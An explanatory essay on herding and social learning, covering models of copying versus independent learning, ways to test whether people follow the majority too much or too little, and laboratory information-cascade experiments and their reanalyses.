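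Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 and the environment changes in one generation out of ten. Independent learners always find the right behaviour but pay 0.2 for it, which leaves them with 0.8. The first copier to appear among them copies a learner from the previous generation, is right 90 percent of the time and earns 0.9. So copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be several changes out of date. If a share p of the population copies, copiers are right with probability

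0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

which falls to 0.8 when p reaches 5/9. At that point both types earn 0.8 and neither has any reason to spread. Learners are right every time and copiers only 80 percent of the time, but the learners' advantage has gone on the cost of learning. The population earns no more than it did before anyone copied.

This prediction is about the earnings of lasting types, so comparing single choices can't test it directly. Rogers's copiers also copy a random person, not the majority. And earnings become equal only if the more successful type keeps replacing the other, which takes generations, or at least many rounds in which people can see what earns more. They need not become equal in an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

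The result also depends on each person either always copying or always learning for themselves. Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda (2007) considered individuals who copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour fails. In the example, if a whole population does this and can recognise failure without lowering their payoff, learning reduces their payoff one time in ten, and they average 0.98.

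### Deviants who help the people behind them

The comparisons so far have held the majority's reliability fixed, but deviants affect how reliable later majorities are. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) uses this to explain why overconfidence persists. Its overconfident "entrepreneurs" ignore the herd, which reveals their private information to everyone else, but they also make more mistakes and die out faster. The best share of entrepreneurs for the group balances these two effects, and depends on the group's size, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate people's signals are.

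In the simple game where signals are right two times in three, whether overconfidence helps depends on the size of the group. Ordinarily a cascade starts early and is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the first ten people are so overconfident that each follows her own signal. They are right 67 percent of the time, and together they make 0.86 fewer correct choices than ten rational people would. Everyone after them can see ten independent signals, so later cascades are right 90 percent of the time. The gains don't make up for the losses until the twentieth person, so a group of fifteen would be better off without the overconfidence.

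Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, find a similar benefit when people read their own signals correctly but underrate everyone else's. They study signals that can be arbitrarily strong. The chance of a signal that puts an option's probability below some small q shrinks like q^α, so very strong signals are rarer when α is higher. People are condescending if the exponent they believe applies to others, α̃, is greater than α.

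In the earlier example of a fifty-person herd that one deviant could overturn, α is 1. With accurate beliefs, the chance that the nth follower breaks a wrong herd falls roughly like 1/n, and the chance that she breaks a right one falls roughly like 1/n². Wrong herds always end, but so slowly that the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. If people believe that α̃ is 1.5, these chances fall like n^(−2/3) and n^(−4/3). Wrong herds then break much sooner, right herds can still last forever, and the expected number of wrong choices is finite.

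Condescension helps the group only if it is mild. Arieli and colleagues prove that the benefit disappears once α̃ exceeds α by 1 or more, because people then trust others so little that they keep breaking away even from correct herds. If people overrate others instead, a wrong herd can last forever. Even when condescension is mild enough to help the group, each person would make better decisions by judging the others correctly, so the people whose departures improve the crowd's record worsen their own.

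### Predictions side by side

This table uses the two-quality population. It shows the change each bias or motive makes compared with correct reasoning when facing the same majority.

| Account | Accuracy of deviants | Accuracy of conformists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, no other motive | At least half right; may be ahead or behind | At least half right; may be ahead or behind |
| Overweighting one's own signal | Lower, possibly below half (69% to 43%) | Higher (87% to 92%) |
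| Redundancy neglect | Higher (71% to 88%) | Lower (78% to 67%); below half among those who gave up a weak contrary signal |
| Random error, one slip in ten | Much lower (69% to 45%) | Slightly lower (87% to 86%) |
| Taste for conformity or fear of sanctions, at a cost k | Higher; at least (1 + k)/2 | Lower; can fall to (1 − k)/2 |
| Reputation, when being wrong alone looks worst | Higher, with few deviants | Lower |
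| Contest with a shared prize | Lower, possibly far below half | Higher |
| Rogers's equilibrium (lasting types) | Independent learners are right more often but earn the same | Copiers are right less often but earn the same |

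## How can accuracy records tell the theories apart?

Two populations can reason differently and still produce the same accuracy record. Suppose that in each, people make 2,000 decisions and the majority is right 65 percent of the time. In one population, everyone has a signal that is right 75 percent of the time. Everyone whose signal contradicts the majority deviates, which is the better choice because the signal is more accurate than the majority. There are 850 deviants, of whom 525 (62 percent) are right, and 1,150 conformists, of whom 975 (85 percent) are right.

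The other population is the earlier mix of weak signals (right 60 percent of the time) and strong ones (right 90 percent), with people who overweight their own signals. Everyone with a contrary signal again deviates, although those with weak signals shouldn't. But the average signal is still right 75 percent of the time, so the counts are the same as before. There are 850 deviants, of whom 525 are right, and 1,150 conformists, of whom 975 are right.

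A researcher who sees only choices and outcomes can't tell these populations apart, however many decisions she collects. Correct reasoning can put either group ahead, so a lead such as the conformists' 23 points doesn't show that the other group reasoned incorrectly.

### Comparing people with what they could have done

A more useful comparison is between each group's success rate and the rate its members would have had by choosing the other option. With two options and equal prizes, anyone who was wrong would have been right if she had switched. So if deviants are right 43 percent of the time, they would have been right 57 percent of the time by following the majority, which requires no private information. A success rate below half therefore means that deviants either reasoned incorrectly or wanted something besides being right, whatever their signals were. The natural explanation is that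 they gave too much weight to their own signals.

Slips can also push deviants' accuracy below half, but data on signals help to identify slips. People who overweight their signals deviate only when those signals contradict the majority, while careless people sometimes deviate even when their signals agree with it. In the earlier example with one slip in ten and a majority that is right 80 percent of the time, 130 of the 408 deviants had signals that agreed with the majority, whereas overweighting would produce no such deviants.

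To detect excessive imitation, a researcher has to look at people who gave up their own signal to follow the majority. If these people are right less than half the time, they would have done better to trust their signals. The accuracy of conformists as a whole can hide this. It did so in the crowd whose members had all heard the same tip, where those who gave up a weak contrary signal were right 44 percent of the time.

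This test requires data on private signals, which are hard to get outside a laboratory. It also can't show whether people follow the majority because they misjudge its accuracy or because they have another motive, such as avoiding a penalty. One way to find out is to ask them privately how likely the majority is to be right. In the same example, people who count the tip eight times would say 74 percent, while people who conform only to avoid a penalty would say 44 percent.

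Weizsäcker tests for both errors at once. For each combination of experiment, earlier choices and private signal, he estimates how often contradicting the signal would be right and compares this with how often participants did so. People who make random errors but have no bias should contradict their signals half the time when doing so is right half the time. If participants reach that rate only when contradicting their signals is right much more than half the time, they are overweighting their signals, and if they reach it when doing so is right less than half the time, they are imitating too much. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker estimates signal quality from the signals participants happened to draw, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure.

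The benchmark of one half also depends on how the experimenter pays people. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), players earn $20 for a correct guess and $5 otherwise, so anyone who prefers more money should choose the more likely answer, regardless of their attitude to risk. With more than two possible payoffs, a cautious player might reasonably choose a different answer.

### What a good average can hide

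Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, set out the general result behind these tests, which Caplin and Martin had proved in 2015. Choices are consistent with the best use of some private information if and only if no wholesale switch would pay, where a wholesale switch means replacing one action with another every time a person took it. If P(a, ω) is how often people took action a when the truth was ω, and u is the value of the result, then for every action a and every alternative b

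Σ P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ P(a, ω) u(b, ω),

where the sums run over all possible truths ω. With two options and equal prizes, this means that each action has to be right at least as often as it is wrong.

The word "some" makes this test easy to pass. A population passes if its members could have had signals that would justify their choices, even if they didn't. The population that overweights its signals passes because its record matches that of people who all have 75 percent signals and use them correctly.

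Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a group's average accuracy is below half, at least some of its members are right less than half the time. But a group with an average above half can still include people who should have chosen differently. Among the overweighters, for example, deviants are right 62 percent of the time overall, but those with strong signals are right 83 percent of the time (315 of 380) and those with weak signals only 45 percent of the time (210 of 470).

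The same problem affects tests for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed judging lenders by how often their loans are repaid. If black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders may be requiring more of them. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which this test goes wrong. A bank lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, but 71 percent of borrowers in one group repay and only 64 percent in the other. The bank applies the same standard to both groups, but one has more applicants who are well above it. The standard shows only in the repayment rate of borrowers who barely qualified, not in the average for all borrowers. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can produce misleading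 results in practice.

Gaebler and Goel's remedy is to look at how often each group gets loans as well as how often it repays them. If one group gets loans less often and repays them more often, it faces a higher standard, provided that its share of applicants steadily rises or falls with the chance of repayment. Similarly, if one group of people deviates less often than another and is right more often when it does, it probably demands stronger evidence before deviating. But the condition can fail when cases in one group are easier to judge than cases in the other. This seriously limits comparisons of experts with novices, since experts' evidence is usually more decisive.

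If a researcher can randomly assign people to conditions that make them more or less willing to deviate, she can directly estimate how often the marginal deviants are right. Suppose one condition produces 380 deviants, of whom 315 are right, and another produces 850, of whom 525 are right. The additional 470 deviants add only 210 correct choices, so they were right about 45 percent of the time.

These tests also take people's information as given. Caplin and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. They were right 67 percent of the time when a correct answer earned a 5 percent chance of a cash prize, and 75 percent of the time when it earned a 95 percent chance. Their answers pass the test at both levels, although they evidently could have looked harder when the chance was only 5 percent. Followers who hardly look at their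 own evidence can pass in the same way.

### Testing numerical forecasts

A numerical forecast shows how far a person moved from the consensus as well as the direction. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, use this to test whether she moved too far. Let z be the outcome, c the consensus she could see and y her private estimate. The consensus and the private estimate each equal the outcome plus independent noise, and she has no other information. If their precisions (one divided by the variance of the noise) are p_c and p_y, the best forecast gives her private estimate the weight

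h = p_y / (p_c + p_y)

and the consensus the rest. Suppose she actually gives her private estimate the weight k. Her forecast f is then ky + (1 − k)c, so f − c = k(y − c). On average, the outcome differs from the consensus by h(y − c). The average of the outcome minus the forecast is therefore

(h − k)(y − c) = (h/k − 1)(f − c).

So if a researcher regresses the outcome minus the forecast on the forecast minus the consensus, the slope should be h/k − 1. It is zero if forecasters weight their information correctly, positive if they deviate too little and negative if they deviate too much. (Chen and Jiang subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, which reverses the signs.)

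For example, a forecaster might expect growth of 3 percent when the consensus is 2 percent, but announce 3.5 percent. If she always exaggerates in this proportion, the slope is −1/3, because the outcome is on average closer to the consensus than her forecast is, by a third of her forecast's distance from the consensus. If she instead always moved her forecast halfway to the consensus, announcing 2.5 percent in this case, the slope would be 1.

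An exaggerated forecast can still be more accurate than the consensus. If a forecaster's private estimate and the consensus have independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1, her honest forecast would weight them equally and have an average squared error of 0.5. If she exaggerates by giving her private estimate three-quarters of the weight, the error rises to 0.625, which is still below the consensus's 1. In general, an exaggerated forecast beats the consensus as long as she gives her private estimate less than twice the correct weight. So finding that bold forecasts beat the consensus doesn't show that forecasters deviate from it by the right amount.

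Distance from the consensus is also a poor measure of exaggeration. Suppose one analyst should give her private estimate a weight of 0.5 but gives it 0.4, while another should give hers 0.1 but gives it 0.15. The first is too cautious and the second exaggerates, yet the first is typically farther from the consensus (0.57 versus 0.47) because better private information justifies larger departures.

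Chen and Jiang also count how often forecasts overshoot, with the outcome falling on the consensus side of the forecast. This should happen half the time if forecasters weight their information correctly, and more often if they exaggerate. Each forecast counts once, so a few extreme errors can't dominate the result as they can in a regression. Opposite errors can still cancel out in both the count and the regression, and in Chen and Jiang's data analysts deviated too much when they forecast above the consensus and too little when they forecast below it.

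Errors in the recorded forecasts can make forecasters seem to exaggerate. A forecast recorded too high by chance seems further above the consensus, and the outcome seems further below the forecast, which makes the slope more negative. If forecasters weight everything correctly but a tenth of the variance in their recorded deviations is noise, the slope is −0.1. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) finds that even an arbitrarily small error in recorded beliefs makes a direct test reject rational expectations for people who have them.

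A negative slope doesn't show why people exaggerate, either. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue that professional forecasters do it to stand out from their competitors. They cite the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay confidential for five years and don't show the same errors. But the Fed's staff may differ from other forecasters in ability as well as in incentives. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute errors in the same survey of professional forecasters to forecasters underestimating the noise in their private information.

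### Finding out whether anyone was influenced

People can agree without influencing each other if they saw the same evidence, as when two analysts raise their forecasts after reading the same company announcement. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other’s Forecasts?* tries to separate influence from shared news by looking at cases where one analyst makes a forecast, a second makes a different one, and the first then revises hers. It measures how much of the gap between the two forecasts the revision closes, and estimates what that share would be if no time had passed between them. The gap then couldn't reflect news that only the second analyst had, so any movement towards his forecast should be due to his influence.

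In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. Suppose the doctors in a hospital prescribe a drug to 60 percent of their patients. They may have ignored one another and followed their own evidence. Or their own evidence may have led them to prescribe it to only 30 percent, but each doctor adds half of the hospital's average rate, which gives 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. Checking how closely each doctor's rate matches the average can't show which explanation is right, because the doctors' own rates make up the average. It is like trying to tell whether a person controls her reflection or the reflection controls her by watching them move together.

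Tests that compare accuracy with 50 percent don't depend on why the majority formed. Deviants who are right 43 percent of the time would have done better by siding with the majority, even if its members hadn't influenced one another. But a researcher can conclude that conformists imitated too much only if she knows that they saw and responded to other people's choices.

Randomly varying what people can see helps tell the theories apart. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes experiments on the forecasting site Estimize that restricted what randomly selected users could see about randomly selected stocks. The more public information users saw, the less weight they gave to their private information, which made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate.

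### Using the right majority and the right outcome

Classifying people by the final majority made sensible first movers look badly wrong in the simple game, and the forecast regression has the same weakness. Suppose the final consensus makes the best use of all the forecasts and news. The outcome will then equal that consensus on average, wherever the early forecasts were. If a researcher measures each forecast's distance from the final consensus, the slope will therefore be −1 even if every forecaster was rational. Chen and Jiang avoid this by calculating the consensus only from forecasts issued at least a day before the one being measured, with more weight on recent ones.

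The crowd can also change the outcome. Voters in later US presidential primaries may back whoever is ahead, helping that candidate win. If a researcher counts a vote for the eventual nominee as correct, followers will look well informed partly because they helped produce the result. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite estimates that early-state voters had far more influence on the 2004 primaries than later ones. The bias can also go the other way, because animals that imitate one another often compete for the same food, territory or mates. Following can then turn out badly even when the information behind it is good. Laboratory games avoid this problem because the right answer is fixed before anyone chooses.

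Sometimes the outcome of the rejected option is unknown. If a lender turns down a borrower whom everyone else would accept, there may be no loan and so no way to know whether the borrower would have repaid. Both options can also be wrong, as when two treatments would both fail. In such cases, the researcher has to estimate how well deviants would have done by following the majority, instead of using one half as the benchmark.

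### Separating taste from influence

Agreement can also come from shared tastes. In *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) ran an online experiment with 174 students in Germany to separate people's own preferences from the influence of others' choices. Participants chose between pairs of paintings and between possible answers to knowledge questions. They made 50 choices of each kind alone, then 10 after seeing what five other people had chosen. Those five had chosen without seeing anyone else's choices, which avoids the reflection problem.

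The researchers needed to know what each person would have chosen without social information, but asking the same question twice might have encouraged people to be consistent. They therefore predicted each preference from related choices. Suppose a participant says she prefers painting C to A by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and B to C by 0.5. The researchers average these to get a preference of 0.5 for B over A. If comparisons with a fourth painting suggest 0.3, the overall estimate is 0.4. This method assumes that people's preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers B to C and C to A also prefers B to A.

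In their model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(λv) × s^f,

where v is its value to the person and s is the share of people she expects to choose it. The parameter λ measures how strongly her own preference affects her choice. The parameter f has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for a newcomer deciding whether to use chopsticks, so a value above 1 means that she follows the majority disproportionately.

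| Task | Own preference (λ) | Social influence (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 2.89 (0.99 to 4.72) | 2.61 (1.81 to 3.55) |
| Paintings | 5.09 (3.25 to 6.75) | 1.22 (0.57 to 2.13) |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimates. For example, a person might have a preference of 0.4 for an option that she expects only 40 percent of people to choose. With the average estimates, she would choose it 82 percent of the time if it were a painting, but 52 percent if it were an answer to a question. A model with both preferences and social influence predicted choices better than a model with either alone.

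But f doesn't show why people respond to others. They may think that the majority is probably right, or they may simply like to agree with it. Two further treatments provide some evidence about their reasons. In one, an outside evaluator saw the six choices and picked one person to receive an extra €10, which gave participants a reason to stand out. In the other, the person picked lost €10, which gave them a reason to blend in. Participants became less conformist about paintings when they could win money and more conformist when they could lose it. Their answers to the knowledge questions were strongly conformist in all the treatments, and the incentives had no detectable effect on them. This is consistent with people following others on factual questions mainly to get the right answer, though a strong general wish to agree could also explain it.

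## In laboratory guessing games, do people follow the majority when they should?

Economists have paid people to play the guessing game since the 1990s. The experimenter knows which signal each person received, so she can identify the people whose signals contradicted the majority's choice.

When following others was the better bet, about four in ten people stuck to their own contrary signal, which is more than correct reasoning can explain. But the first large study of the question overstated this reluctance, and players lost less from it than one might expect.

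### Students and traders

Many later experimenters adapted the version of the game that Anderson and Holt (1997) designed in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Urn A held two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held one marked a and two marked b. One urn was chosen by throwing a die. Six undergraduates then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and guess which urn it came from. Everyone heard each guess, and a correct guess earned $2. A session lasted 15 rounds, and the students guessed in a new order each round.

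Each draw is a signal that is right two times in three, so this is the simple game worked through earlier. Someone who has heard two guesses of A should guess A even if she drew a b. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which one was possible, or 73 percent. This is a good result for a theory that requires undergraduates to work out conditional probabilities in their heads, but in the other 15 rounds someone should have followed the majority and did not.

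Students have little practice at judging what other people know, and professionals might do better. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran the game at the Chicago Board of Trade with 55 traders and other market professionals from the floor, and compared them with 54 students at the University of Maryland. Each correct guess paid professionals $4 and students $1.

The two groups made 1,647 decisions. In 441 of these, Bayes' rule told a person to go against her own signal, and people did so 245 times (56 percent). The professionals were more stubborn than the students:

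| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose as Bayes' rule recommends, all decisions | 81% | 75% |
| Gave up their own signal when Bayes' rule recommends it | 61% | 49% |

Yet the earnings of the two groups did not differ significantly. The table's scoring rule helps explain this. It assumes that everyone ahead of a person reasoned correctly, but 22 percent of all decisions in the experiment failed that standard. Suppose the first two people try to follow their own signals, but each picks the opposite option by mistake one time in five. Their guesses are then right 60 percent of the time instead of 67. Two guesses of A give odds of 2.25:1 in favour of A instead of 4:1, and a third person who has drawn a b faces odds of only 9:8 in favour of A. If she guesses B, the table counts it as an error, but her expected winnings fall by only about 6 percent of the prize.

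Alevy and colleagues think the professionals were better at telling good public information from bad. They relied on their own signals more than students did, but when they followed others, they paid more attention to how informative those people's choices were. They also took part in significantly fewer cascades on the wrong urn. Among the professionals, those with more market experience came closer to Bayes' rule, and day traders were much more likely than the rest to join a cascade.

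In some sessions the researchers added four balls marked a to each urn, which makes simply counting guesses misleading. Urn A now has six a's and one b, and urn B has five a's and two b's. Drawing an a favours A by only 6:5, while drawing a b favours B by 2:1. Suppose the first three people guess A, A and B, and a fourth draws an a. Three a's and one b put the odds of A against B at 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ÷ 2, or about 0.86, so B is slightly more likely. She should guess B, even though her own ball and two of the three earlier guesses favour A.

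With these urns, students and professionals each made the correct decision 76 percent of the time when a head count of the signals gave the right answer. When the head count gave the wrong answer, students were correct 49 percent of the time and professionals 42 percent. Again, some of these mistakes only slightly reduced the chance of being right. The fourth person in the example is right 54 percent of the time if she chooses B and 46 percent if she chooses A.

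### What would have paid

Weizsäcker's pooled data make it possible to judge people's guesses by the empirically optimal action instead of by Bayes' rule. Suppose 200 people in one experiment heard two guesses of A and then drew a b, and the urn turned out to be A in 130 of those cases. Guessing A against their own draw would have been right 65 percent of the time, so A was the empirically optimal action, regardless of how many of them chose it. If 90 of them guessed A, the situation is plotted on a graph at 65 percent on the horizontal axis, for how often contradicting the draw would have been right, and 45 percent on the vertical axis, for how often people did it. A curve fitted through the points for every situation in 13 experiments shows how strongly people responded when following others was the better choice.

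The curve ran well below the middle of the graph, where it would have passed without a bias. Weizsäcker estimates that the average participant contradicted her signal only if the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1. When following others was empirically optimal, participants did so 44 percent of the time. In these situations, they earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, according to an early version of Weizsäcker's paper, compared with the 50 percent they would have earned by tossing a coin.

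In Weizsäcker's regressions, which cover 16,749 decisions, people whose signals opposed the majority made the empirically optimal choice 29 percentage points less often than others in otherwise similar positions, and they won 20 points less often. They would have won less often even with perfect judgement, because conflicting evidence makes the right answer harder to guess. But 6 to 11 points of the gap in wins remained after Weizsäcker allowed for how much the available choices paid.

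Participants did better when everyone before them had made the same choice. People in early positions then mostly followed their own signals, but those in later positions learned from the others fairly quickly, and their choices came close to what correct judgement would produce. When the earlier choices were mixed, people with good reason to go against their own signals went against them much less often.

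### How much of the reluctance was noise?

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel object to estimating signal quality from the balls people happened to draw. It may not be obvious why this method should make people look too stubborn, since chance can push the estimate in either direction.

A dozen people who each choose first, with signals that are right two times in three, have nobody to follow and should go with their signals. But about one time in fifteen, more than half of them will get a misleading signal. Under Weizsäcker's method, contradicting the signal then appears to have been the better choice, and everyone who sensibly followed their signal counts as having failed to do so. Lucky draws don't cause this error, because they only confirm that people should go with their signals. So the situations in which people seemingly should have contradicted their signals include some in which the signals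 were unlucky. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found four experimental treatments in which even the first person appeared to have reason to go against her own signal.

To see how much this matters, they simulated players from the quantal response model, who judge the odds correctly but make random mistakes, which are less frequent when λ is high. With λ at 1.5, the method based on actual draws estimated that these players reached the point of following others half the time at about 0.66. That is almost as high as the 0.68 Weizsäcker found for real people, even though the simulated players had no bias.

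To correct this, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true signal qualities and took only people's behaviour from the data. They analysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants in 13 experiments. About 95 percent of this data is also in Weizsäcker's collection.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues | Correct judgement with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people followed others when it was empirically optimal | 44% | 60% | depends on the error rate |
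| Chance of being right at which the average person follows others half the time | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| The same chance as odds | 2.1:1 | 1.6:1 | 1:1 |

The reluctance shrinks but doesn't go away. The curve still misses the middle of the graph by much more than chance can explain, so Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, like Weizsäcker, reject the hypothesis that participants judged the odds correctly.

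Carelessness alone can't account for the corrected figures either. Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they should have gone with their own signals, and 60 percent of the time when they should have followed others. In the same two situations, simulated players with λ at 1.5 chose correctly 64 and 56 percent of the time, and more careful ones, with λ at 15, did so 96 and 88 percent of the time. The gap was 8 points for both simulated groups and 32 for real people. If carelessness were the only reason people followed others just 60 percent of the time when they should have, they would also have made many more mistakes when they should have gone with their own signals.

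The lopsidedness nearly disappears when measured in money. Participants earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals. Their mistakes were mostly ones that cost little. A person who refuses to follow others when following is right 55 percent of the time still earns 45/55, or 82 percent, of what she could have, but she earns only a quarter of it when following is right 80 percent of the time.

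The reanalysis also changes the explanation for why people learn more from a unanimous crowd. Weizsäcker thought such a crowd is easier to interpret. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues find instead that it provides better evidence, and that people respond to it no better than to a mixed crowd that provides equally good evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the true reluctance is closer to Weizsäcker's estimate, at least in the most common situations. Luck in the draws should matter less in situations that many people faced, and for those that came up more than 100 times, Weizsäcker's fitted line still reaches one half at about 0.66. But Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel later collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment and found hardly any bias towards people's own signals. The size of the bias evidently depends on the details of the game, and under some conditions people imitate too much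 instead.

### Why people hold on to their own signals

The first person's choice can help show whether people overrate their own signals or underrate the people ahead of them.

De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, asked people for probabilities instead of guesses. A good was worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The first person received a signal that was right 70 percent of the time and gave her probability that the good was worth 100. A second person saw her answer and gave his own probability. He then received a signal of the same quality and gave a new probability. A scoring rule rewarded honest answers.

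The answers of people who answered first varied a lot, but the median was about what Bayes' rule recommends, which counts against the idea that people generally overrate their own signals. The typical second person gave the first person's answer less weight than the signal behind it deserved, even though people who answered first very rarely misread which way their signals pointed. He then gave his own signal the correct weight if it agreed with what he already believed, but treated it as more than one signal if it disagreed.

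Bayes' rule does not allow this. Suppose he trusts the first person enough to put the chance of a high value at 65 percent, and then gets a signal pointing to a low value. The chance should fall to about 44 percent. The 65 percent already includes any doubts he has about the first person, so if he thinks "my signal points the other way, so perhaps she got it wrong," he counts those doubts twice. If he dismisses her answer altogether, he ends up at 30 percent, as if he had never seen it.

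De Filippis and colleagues tested this explanation with two treatments. In one, a single person received both signals. Answers still varied, but people no longer gave extra weight to a contradicting signal, so the effect depends on having another person to doubt. In the other, the second person estimated how likely it was that the first had seen a favourable signal. His own signal is almost no evidence about that, since a first mover who says 70 has almost certainly seen one. Yet people lowered their answers substantially after a contradicting signal.

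An ordinary guessing game can't reveal this asymmetry. Someone who hears a guess of A and draws an a will guess A however much weight she gives her draw, so bias shows only in the guesses of people whose draw contradicts the guess they heard. Earlier researchers who saw those people follow their own draws could easily conclude that everyone always overweights private information.

*Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2017), by some of the same researchers, had reached a conclusion closer to that one. In longer sequences, people announced probabilities after seeing all earlier announcements. Redundancy neglect would give the earliest signals too much influence, whereas people who trust their own signals more than other people's would give recent signals too much. The announcements fitted the overconfidence model and not redundancy neglect.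 But "overconfidence" here means trusting one's own signal more than others' signals, so someone who uses her own signal correctly and discounts everyone else's would make much the same announcements. The behaviour of the median first mover in the experiment by De Filippis and colleagues suggests that this discounting explains much of the result.

Distrust of other people's reasoning may not fully explain why people give too little weight to what others know. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon and colleagues, 2026), 500 people in Chennai guessed the share of red balls in an urn from two sets of draws. Some made both sets themselves. In the main treatment, two people made one set each and could tell each other face to face what they had drawn. Guesses responded 54 percent less to a partner's draws than to a person's own, and an extra draw by a partner improved earnings 82 percent less than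 an extra draw of one's own. Poor conversation could explain some of this, but people also discounted their partners' draws when the experimenters reported them directly. With direct reports, nobody had to infer a signal from a choice or wonder whether the partner had reasoned badly. People seem to give extra weight to evidence they gathered themselves.

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, charged participants for their signals. This is a useful test because someone who plans to follow the crowd whatever her signal shows has no reason to buy one. Participants bought more signals than they should have, though fewer once a cascade was under way. Kübler and Weizsäcker concluded that people overestimate how often others make mistakes, and that they learn from those ahead of them without realising that those people were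 also learning from others.

Distrust should make a person follow less and redundancy neglect should make her follow more, but together they can explain a pattern in the experiments that neither explains alone. Suppose signals are right two times in three, and a person counts every choice she sees as half a signal and treats each one as independent. After two A's, she puts the odds that A is correct at 2:1, where correct reasoning would give 4:1. If her own signal then favors B, she is back to even odds and may well stick to her signal. After three A's, she puts the odds at about 2.8:1 and follows. After eight, she puts them at 16:1, although the correct odds in a cascade are still 4:1.

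So the same person doubts a short herd too much and a long one too little. March and Ziegelmeyer (2009), in *Behavioral Social Learning*, list regularities from laboratory cascades that look very much like this. Cascades start later than the theory predicts, and people with weak contrary signals often break short ones. Long cascades are stable, even when someone with a strong contrary signal ought to break them. People also grow more confident with each further choice that agrees, when in theory the later choices add nothing. (In practice they do add a little. If half the people with contrary signals stick to them, a third A raises the odds from 4:1 to 5:1.)

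Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues found a related result in much larger groups than Anderson and Holt's, with 20 or 40 people choosing in turn. Most cascades were short, and later ones lasted longer than earlier ones. Random errors explained much of the behaviour, but the researchers' model fit better when it also assumed that people gave their own signals too much weight.

### How people who break a herd fare

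The corrected figures imply that participants who stuck to their own signals when they should have followed others were right about 40 percent of the time, and would have been right about 60 percent of the time if they had followed. If following would be right with probability m in each of these situations, then participants, who followed 60 percent of the time, were right with probability 0.6m + 0.4(1 − m). They earned 87 percent of the best possible result, so this sum equals 0.87m, which makes m about 0.6. Allowing m to vary between situations changes these figures very little.

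The evidence of bias is that people stuck to their signals so often, and that on average they needed a 61 percent chance of being right before they would follow the majority half the time. A rate below one half is not evidence by itself, because these are by definition the situations in which following was the better choice.

March and Ziegelmeyer give an example of a population with almost the same success rate. Half the people reason correctly. A sixth ignore their own signals, a sixth count them as if they had drawn the same ball twice, and a sixth as if they had drawn it three times. Everyone knows these proportions. If signals are right two times in three, two guesses of A give odds of 3.25:1 for A instead of 4:1, because the second person may have copied the first blindly. A third person whose signal is b then faces odds of about 1.6:1 for A. If she reasons correctly or ignores her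 signal, she follows the others. If she overweights her signal, she guesses B and is right 38 percent of the time.

Deviants would look better than this if we counted everyone who departed from the majority. In the same population, the second person chooses against the first if he has a contrary signal and doesn't ignore it. He is right half the time, the same as if he had conformed, so deviating is not a mistake. Most deviants are of this kind, because the second person deviates far more often than the third person breaks a herd. Deviants in the two positions together are right 48 percent of the time.

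The professionals and students in the experiment by Alevy and colleagues may have lost more accuracy by not following the majority when they should have. In 245 decisions, someone went against her own signal when Bayes' rule implied she should, and 190 of those guesses (78 percent) were right. In another 196 decisions, Bayes' rule implied that people should go against their signals, but they didn't. If the guess implied by Bayes' rule was as reliable in those cases, the people who rejected it were right only 22 percent of the time. It was probably less reliable, however, because people are more willing to give up a signal when the evidence against it is strong, so those who kept theirs will often have faced weaker evidence. Everyone in a round is also guessing about the same urn, so a few lucky or unlucky rounds can change these percentages a good deal.

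People later in the line benefit when someone ahead of them breaks a herd too readily. In March and Ziegelmeyer's population, a third person who chooses B after two A's must have drawn a b, and everyone behind her can work that out. The odds for A drop to about 1.6:1, so a fourth person who reasons correctly and draws a b will also choose B. In the long sequences that Goeree and colleagues studied, a correct cascade tended to form after a break, whether the broken cascade had been right or wrong.

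## When does following the majority make people worse off?

In the simple guessing game, people lost money mainly by following others too little. But that game is unusually favorable to followers. When people with equally good signals choose one at a time, the majority is almost always a better guide than a single signal, so copying it without thinking works about as well as reasoning correctly. Researchers have since varied who can see whose choices and how much each person knows. In some of these games, people relied on others' choices so heavily that they would have done better without seeing them.

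### Adding up other people's numbers

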